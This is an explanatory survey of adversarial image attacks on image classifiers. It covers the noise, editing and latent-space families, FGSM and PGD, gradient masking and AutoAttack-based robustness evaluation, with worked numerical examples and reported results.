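# Three families of adversarial image attacks: noise, image editing and latent space

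## What an adversarial image is and how the attacks fall into three families

An adversarial image is a picture made so that an image classifier mislabels it while people still label it correctly. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "school bus". Interest in fooling classifiers grew after Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that a small change to the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph could change the classifier's label, although most people could not tell the two photographs apart. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example in which a network called VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, then mislabels it after an attack that changes no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

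Definitions of an adversarial image vary. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an existing photograph. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stays closer to the original discovery and requires the input to resemble an unaltered sample. A definition between these two requires only that people still name the object correctly, which makes it possible to compare noise, colour changes and pictures made from scratch.

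### From pixel values to a gradient

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so x has 150,528 numbers at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). The network passes x through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score, called a logit, for each label. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest logit.

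The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by their total. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the probability of "cat" is about 0.84. The loss measures how badly the classifier did on this picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right label. Here the loss is 0.17. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the classifier's answer becomes "dog", the probability of "cat" falls to 0.35 and the loss rises to 1.05.

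Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. To choose the adjustment, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is a list as long as x, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that pixel value increases slightly. The same procedure that trains networks computes the whole list in one backward pass. For a small change d, the rise in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value.

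That sum has many terms, which is partly why invisible changes can have such a large effect. If every gradient entry has a size of 0.001 and the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that raises the loss, each term contributes only 0.00001. Together, the 150,528 terms add about 1.5 to the loss.

### What the attacker knows, aims at and may spend

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights, and black-box if the attacker can only submit pictures and read the model's answers. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, which fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. An attacker without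 the gradient can estimate it from many queries, or can build the picture on a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, and then try it on the target classifier, the model the attack is meant to fool. Researchers call it transfer when a picture built on a surrogate also fools the target.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. If the classifier labels a picture of a cat "fox", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aimed at "dog" has failed.

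Then there is the size of the change, and the literature contains two ways of posing the problem. One fixes a budget ε and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, y the right label, L the loss and ‖d‖ some measure of how large d is. The other looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖d‖ over d, subject to f(x + d) ≠ y

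The first yields an attack success rate at the chosen budget or, for the defender, a robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The second yields a distance for each picture. If both searches were perfect, the success rate at budget ε would equal the share of correctly labelled pictures whose smallest distance is at most ε.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an exact search for adversarial images is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical for large networks, so researchers rely on approximate searches. These can miss adversarial images that a better search would find, so a reported robust accuracy can be far too high. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than claimed. They also offer a check that needs no new attack. An attacker with more freedom can always imitate one with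 less, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, and an untargeted attack at least as well as a targeted one. When a paper reports the opposite, one of the searches most likely got stuck.

### Three ways to measure a change

The measure ‖d‖ is nearly always one of three norms. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel. The following example alters a picture of three grey pixels, with the values 100, 150 and 200, in three ways.

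| New values | Change d | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 150, 196 | 3, 0, −4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 100, 150, 206 | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 103, 153, 203 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 3 |

The first alteration is the smallest in L2, the second in L0 and the third in L-infinity. An L0 budget therefore allows large changes to a few pixels, while an L-infinity budget allows small changes to all of them. Papers usually write L-infinity budgets as fractions such as 4/255, meaning 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

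None of the three norms matches what people see very well. If a white stripe on black, with the pixel values 0, 255, 0, moves one pixel to the right, the values become 0, 0, 255, and the change is 0, −255, 255. The L-infinity norm of that change is 255, the largest possible, and its L2 norm is about 361, yet hardly anyone would notice a one-pixel shift in a full-size photograph. Gilmer and colleagues use the one-pixel shift as an example, and they also point out that pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can differ dramatically in how altered they look. An attacker who cares about what people notice therefore has good reason to consider changes with larger norms too.

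### Three variables to search over

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) roughly divide adversarial image attacks into three types. Noise-based attacks add noise to the picture. Image editing-based attacks change one of its properties, such as hue or brightness. Latent space-based attacks alter the variables from which a generator (an image-producing model) makes the picture. Zhu and colleagues made this division to distinguish their own attack, which searches over the words of a text-to-image prompt and belongs to none of the three types.

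The difference between the families is easiest to grasp as a difference in what the attacker searches over:

- Noise: maximise L(f(x + d), y) over a pixel change d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.
- Editing: maximise L(f(T(x, t)), y) over the settings t of an edit T, with t inside an allowed range.
- Latent space: maximise L(f(G(z)), y) over a latent code z, the list of numbers that the generator G turns into a picture.

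In the noise family, d has one entry per pixel value, and the attacker can set each entry independently. Only the limit on its norm keeps the image recognisable. Zhu and colleagues include in this family the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the gradient; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model.

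An edit may have very few settings. Rotating and shifting a picture takes three numbers, an angle and two distances, so an attacker can try a grid of values without computing any gradient. The attack limits the range of t instead of the norm, because a rotation by 20 degrees changes almost every pixel value in a photograph of a dog, yet people still call it a dog. Zhu and colleagues list rotation, flipping and adjustments of hue, saturation and brightness among the early methods. Some later methods use a differentiable renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of shapes and light and lets gradients pass back through the computation.

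With a generator, the attacker relies on G to keep the picture plausible. The two main kinds of generator are the generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones, and the diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. To attack a particular photograph x, the attacker first finds a code z₀ for which G(z₀) is close to x, then changes the code. If no particular photograph is needed, the attacker can start from a random code. The codes are often much shorter than the pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open diffusion model, compresses the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 pixel picture to 4,096 numbers.

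Where T or G is differentiable, the gradient with respect to the pixels serves these families as well. For an edit, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂t = (∂T/∂t)ᵀ ∇ₓL

The rate at which the loss changes with the setting is a sum over all pixel values. Each term is the rate at which a pixel value changes with the setting, multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel value. For a generator, G replaces T and z replaces t.

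The result of any attack that starts from a photograph x can be written as x + d, where d is the new picture minus the original. The families therefore differ in which changes the attacker can make and in what keeps those changes from ruining the picture, rather than in the kind of result they produce. The third formula doesn't cover every method that Zhu and colleagues class as latent space attacks. They describe some that fine-tune the generator, which changes its weights rather than the latent code.

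### Attacks that fit two families

An attacker can take the variable from one family and the limit from another, since the two are separate choices. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, change the code to raise the loss of a surrogate, and decode the result. But they also hold the decoded picture to an L-infinity budget of 16/255, as an attacker who adds noise would. They enforce this budget softly, with a penalty that applies wherever a pixel value differs from the original by more than 16/255 and grows with the excess. A hard limit would be awkward, because clipping the pixels and encoding the picture again would not preserve the structure of the code. At each of 150 steps, they average the loss over four random resizings and crops so that the picture keeps its effect when another classifier rescales it.

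Shaar and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures, with the network ResNet-50 as surrogate. It succeeded on average 89.9% of the time across nine classifiers, against 83.4% for P2FA, the best of the rival attacks. Both averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which both attacks reached 100%. P2FA was ahead on the four other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The latent search's advantage came entirely from four networks built on the newer transformer design, which relates patches of the picture to one another. On one of them, ViT-B/16, the latent search succeeded 71.3% of the time and P2FA 39.4%. Shaar and colleagues ran the rivals with their recommended settings and held their own attack to its budget only by a penalty, so the comparison does not exactly equalise the size of the change. Still, the results suggest that the choice of search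 variable affects which classifiers an attack carries over to, even under a pixel budget.

Other mixtures are older. Some attackers train a generator to output bounded noise and add it to a photograph, but the result still belongs with noise. Zhu and colleagues list a GAN-based method by Hu and colleagues under latent space, although its code controls only part of the scene, a natural-looking patch put in front of an object detector. A warp that gives every pixel its own displacement is an edit, but with two settings per pixel it gives the attacker about as much freedom as noise does. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on vision sensors, puts hybrids in a separate class, such as gradient-based noise combined with a geometric distortion.

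### Other ways to divide the same attacks

Guo and colleagues divide attacks by where they operate: pixel space, the physical world or latent space. This division helps show what conditions an attack must withstand. A physically realisable attack, such as a sticker on a road sign or a printed pair of spectacle frames, must work despite printing errors and changes in light, distance and viewing angle. Their scheme has no separate category for editing. Their definition of "latent space" is also wider than that of Zhu and colleagues, because it includes attacks on the classifier's internal features, the intermediate numbers between its input and its logits. One paper's "latent-space attack" may therefore search a generator's latent code, while another's searches the target classifier's internal features.

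*A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) divides attacks by the structure of the change: noise, patch, transformation or semantic. For each of 38 attacks, it separately records whether the change is bounded by a norm, a perceptual measure or nothing. Keeping structure and bound apart helps readers see which threat an experiment assumed. The borders between classes are no firmer than in other schemes. The semantic class includes an attack that imitates an image filter and one that generates images from scratch with a GAN, two attacks that Zhu and colleagues would put in different families. The transformation class includes the translation-invariant method, which adds bounded noise and uses shifts only to make that noise transfer better. Finer divisions have followed as the field has grown. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) sorts just the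 diffusion attacks on image classifiers into four families, one of which is the search for a latent code.

Gilmer and colleagues start instead from what an attacker would need in order to profit from the mistake. They distinguish five degrees of freedom.

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives a picture and may make only changes that no one can detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives a picture and may change it visibly, provided the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the video to slip past a copyright filter, and the viewers will not mind.
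- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks to a person like a real input, such as a disguised face that passes a guard.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload. Spam is the familiar case.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

The purpose of these classes is to make researchers name the threat they are defending against. Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences assumed a given picture and a perturbation with a small norm. This setting is closest to the first class, for which they could not find one convincing real-world case. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock it over. This argument is about security and does not affect other reasons for studying small perturbations, such as an interest in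 how networks generalise. But it shows why editing and generators matter. A colour change that everyone can see may still preserve the content, and a generator can supply non-suspicious inputs without a starting photograph.

### Restricted and unrestricted attacks

The last common division is between restricted attacks, which keep the change to the pixels within a limit set by a norm, and unrestricted attacks, which have no such limit. The distinction matters for defence because adversarial training (training on adversarial images) and certified guarantees usually assume a norm and a budget. It also matters for evaluation, because a small norm gives some assurance that the change is hard to notice. Without one, evaluators have to ask people whether they notice the change.

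Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, complained that the literature used "unrestricted" loosely, and wrote a formal definition. It starts from an original picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier f returns. A transformation that no norm on pixel change characterises turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

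1. **Semantic preservation.** The label that human annotators most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. **Attack success.** f(x′) differs from that label.
3. **Δ-imperceptibility.** |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks, E is the average, and x comes from the same source as the originals. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance Δ at 0.2.

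Without the starting assumption, an attacker could claim success by leaving unchanged a picture that the classifier already got wrong, or by pushing the classifier from one valid label to another on a picture that has two. The assumption also affects how to read success rates, since a rate over all attacked pictures differs from a rate over only those the classifier first got right.

The third condition compares x′ with other pictures from its source, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet contains many old, badly lit, low-resolution pictures, so an adversarial image with the same faults meets the condition. Because the condition relies on averages, it seems better suited to judging an attack's output as a whole than a single picture.

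The definition excludes images that an attacker generates from scratch, because there is no x to compare them with. It includes attacks that keep to a norm budget in the latent space, since a small change to the latent code can still change the pixels without limit. The third condition, imperceptibility, is the hardest to meet. Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks and three that use diffusion models, and all six failed this condition according to the ratings they collected. Most papers that call an attack unrestricted claim only that no norm limits the change to the pixels, which is less than the definition requires.

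## FGSM and PGD, which add noise along the gradient

The first noise attack on deep networks, which went online in December 2013 and to a conference in 2014, needed a long search for every picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier return a wrong label l of their choice:

minimise ‖d‖₂ over d, subject to f(x + d) = l, with every value of x + d between 0 and 1

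They could not solve this exactly, so they turned the condition on the label into a penalty and minimised c·‖d‖ + L(f(x + d), l). L is small when the classifier gives l a high probability, and the constant c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. The picture keeps its original label if c is too high and changes more than it needs to if c is too low, so they repeated the minimisation for different values of c. Each run used L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves, and needed many passes through the network.

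The search found a close adversarial image for every picture tested. It made AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The search also worked against networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, a root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise more than four times as strong, with a standard deviation of 0.3, caused errors on only 4.3% of the digits, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size.

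### Many small changes that agree in sign

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial images as scattered pockets in the space of possible images that random sampling would rarely hit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, in which a linear score is enough to produce them.

A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. Within an L-infinity budget of ε, the score rises most if every value changes by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, this raises the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε.

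Random noise lacks this agreement in sign, so about half of its changes push the score one way and half the other. Most of them cancel, and the total typically grows only with the square root of n. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, changes that all agreed added about 1.5 to the loss, while changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.004.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this argument to any network by treating its loss as if it were linear around the picture x:

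x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient entry moves by the full perturbation budget, regardless of the entry's size. FGSM needs one backward pass, while L-BFGS needs many.

Suppose a classifier of three-pixel pictures outputs "cat" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.8 is positive and "dog" when it is negative. A picture of a cat with pixel values (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.25, so the classifier is right. The loss rises as this score falls, so its gradient has the signs (−, +, −), opposite to those of the weights. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its sign, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.10, and the output changes to "dog".

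The three changes lowered the score by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Raising all three pixels by 0.1 would have been an equally large change in L-infinity, but it would have raised the score to 0.40. Because this score is exactly linear, no other change within the budget lowers it more than FGSM's. Any budget above 0.25/3.5, or about 0.071, is enough to flip the label.

### What one step achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on a logistic regression that distinguishes threes from sevens in MNIST, a case where the method is exact. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. They then attacked deeper models, including maxout networks, whose units compute piecewise linear functions. They also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

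| Test set and classifier | Budget (L-infinity) | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These error rates cover all the attacked test pictures, including any that the classifier had already got wrong. On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed pictures whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

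In the best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step. These percentages come from the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures. The step changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit picture after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), this change is too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. The example therefore shows an attack on the network's numerical input, but does not establish that someone could have sent the altered picture to another person as an ordinary file.

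### How far the linear account goes

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose units such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Part of their evidence was that an attack as crude as FGSM succeeds. They also moved an image of one digit along the FGSM direction by varying ε, and the logits changed in nearly straight segments. Once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, which is much more consistent with adversarial examples filling a broad region than a small pocket.

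The account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If separately trained networks all resemble the same linear classifier, a change that fools one should cause the same mistake in others. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits on a maxout network and tested them on two other models. When the maxout network and a softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and so behaves much less linearly. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

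The gradient at x seems to describe the loss well near x but poorly further away. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. At the smallest budgets, the attack halved the share of images whose top label was right. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until the budget reached 32, after which it fell towards zero, but by then people could not recognise the images either. If the loss had been linear across the whole budget, a budget of 32 would have reduced accuracy far more than a budget of 2.

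### Kurakin's iterative method

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and to compute the gradient again after each. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. For example, a pixel that starts at 250 under a budget of 8 must stay between 242 and 255. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of 8 therefore gets 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget. The rule is a heuristic, chosen by trial and to save computing time.

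They also introduced a targeted version. ImageNet has many closely related labels, so an untargeted attack may only change the network's answer from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for the label that the network considers least likely. This moves the image towards that label, so the network might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

On the same 50,000 pictures, the basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at every budget below 48. The least-likely-label version made the network misclassify most pictures even at fairly small budgets. Both methods left the content of the picture intact at budgets where FGSM had begun to destroy it.

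But the finer noise was also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to the network. A large fraction still fooled it, although the attack didn't account for the camera. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the FGSM pictures survived printing and photographing best and the least-likely-label pictures worst. Noise fitted closely to exact pixel values loses more of its effect when a printer and a lens alter those values.

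### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterative method with a random beginning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard noise attack. In its L-infinity form it works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the photograph, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
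3. Project the result into the budget: wherever a value now differs from the original photograph by more than ε, bring it back to a difference of exactly ε.
4. Clip all values to the valid range, such as 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Start again from new random noise if there is time. The attack succeeds on a photograph if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

Under an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection scales the total change down to length ε if it is longer.

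Little of this was new in 2017. Mądry and colleagues credit the multi-step form to a companion paper by the same three authors as the printing experiment, and they mention earlier work that added a random change before applying FGSM. They contributed evidence that the search is reliable. They attacked five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, each from 100,000 random starting points, and compared the final losses. The runs ended at pictures that were far apart, yet the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find pictures with a much higher loss than PGD does. A few isolated pictures with a much higher loss might still exist, but they thought such an attack was unlikely to reach them.

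### Why several steps find what one step misses

The advantage of small steps is visible with only two pixels. Let u and v be the changes to them, and let the classifier's score be

0.10 − u − 0.5v + 10v²

A negative score means a wrong label. The unaltered picture scores 0.10, and neither pixel may change by more than 0.1. At the start, the score falls by 1 for each unit of u and by 0.5 for each unit of v, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full 0.1. The score becomes 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05, and the label is still right. The squared term is negligible near the start, but here it adds more to the score than the linear term in v subtracts.

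Now take four steps of 0.025, starting from the unaltered picture so that the two attacks are easy to compare.

| Step | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.025 | −0.006 |

After one step, the score's rate of change with respect to v is −0.5 + 20 × 0.025 = 0, so the attack stops changing v and uses its remaining steps to change u. A shorter step would not have made FGSM succeed, because FGSM must move both pixels by the same amount, and the score never falls below 0.04 along that line.

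The same effect appears in real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, using pictures that PGD had altered. They then measured how many test pictures each network classified correctly under increasingly strong attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the settings used in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
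| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Within each column, the network stays the same and only the attack changes. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

When a search misses adversarial images, the measured robust accuracy is too high, sometimes impossibly high. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its real robust accuracy must be lower, because any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

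Training against a weak attack also makes a network look more robust than it is. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM pictures, its error rate on new FGSM pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained this way learns to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes, and has no robustness against PGD. Their own min-max training therefore uses many steps of PGD to find the worst pictures it can, and trains the network on those.

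A defence can also deprive the attacker of a useful gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the defender of the three-pixel classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The score then changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM changes nothing and PGD stays at its random starting point. The classifier passes the test, even though the picture (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) still scores −0.10.

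Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose construction necessarily causes masking. They distinguish three causes and give an answer to each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding, which have no usable derivative. The attacker runs the network forwards as it is, but on the backward pass substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding returns nearly what it receives, so the attacker can leave it out of the backward pass altogether. In the three-pixel example, this recovers the signs −, +, −.
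- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the picture or the network at random each time. One gradient is then a poor guide, and the attacker averages the gradients of many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that pass the picture through a long chain of computations. Here the attacker looks for a different set of variables, from which the gradient does not have to pass through the whole chain.

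Athalye and colleagues then tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that all claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the defences' designers had chosen. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its claims held up.

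Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient is masked, though they warned that the list might not cover every case. An iterative attack may do worse than a one-step attack, or a white-box attack worse than a black-box one. Both signs resemble the consistency check by Gilmer and colleagues. Random sampling may also find adversarial images where the gradient finds none, a larger budget may bring no more successes, or an unlimited attack may still fail on some images. Despite the warning, researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. A defence may still be masking its gradients even if it shows none of the signs. If it does show one, it needs to be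 tested with a better attack before anyone reports its robust accuracy.

### Mistakes in the attack itself

Masking can arise without any special defence. Suppose a network gives the logits 3, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", and all its logits are then multiplied by 100. The classifier makes the same decisions as before, because every picture keeps the same highest-scoring label. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that it rounds to 1 in single precision. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both zero.

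*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that PGD had practically no effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, because almost all entries of the gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

The step size is another source of error. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the attacker keeps taking steps of 0.1. The change u reaches 0.1 and stays there, while v alternates between 0.1 and 0. The score therefore alternates between 0.05 and 0 and never becomes negative. More steps do not help, so readers can learn little about an attack's strength from the number of steps a paper reports. Croce and Hein saw the same levelling-off in real networks, where PGD's loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations. Extremely small steps avoided this plateau,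 but the final result was no better.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein concluded that evaluators needed a test with nothing to tune, so they built AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

Auto-PGD, the basis of two of the four attacks, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which let it explore widely, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far. In the two-pixel example, halving a step of 0.1 twice gives 0.025, which is small enough to find the wrong label.

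One version of Auto-PGD raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label. For the logits 3, 1 and 0, with "cat" the correct label, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or about −0.67. If the attack changes the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the loss rises to 0.25. A positive loss always means that the predicted label is wrong. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes neither loss value. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits.

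Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the border between two labels, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. Square Attack is a black-box attack that searches at random with up to 5,000 queries, so masking the gradient cannot stop it.

In a comparison on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the choice of loss affected robust accuracy more than the step rule did. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the logit ratio loss.

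Each of the four attacks can fail badly on its own, which is the reason for using all four, but averages hide these failures. The following robust accuracies, in per cent, are for four CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation, at a budget of about 8/255. One network was trained with PGD, and the others come from papers by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

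| | PGD training | Atzmon | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio | 44.3 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four together | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reported by the designers | 47.0 | 43.2 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

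Pang and colleagues' network would have seemed almost immune if tested only with the cross-entropy attack, but two of the other attacks fooled it on every picture. FAB had no effect on Xiao and colleagues' network, and the black-box attack worked best against it. On the network with PGD training, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other. This somewhat supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, but only for networks trained with their method.

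AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without a random component. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. Most of the original evaluations were not careless, and some had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial image, so its results are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench then covered more than 120 defended models. It listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate, so that results from stronger attacks could be included.

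### FGSM and PGD in 2025 and 2026

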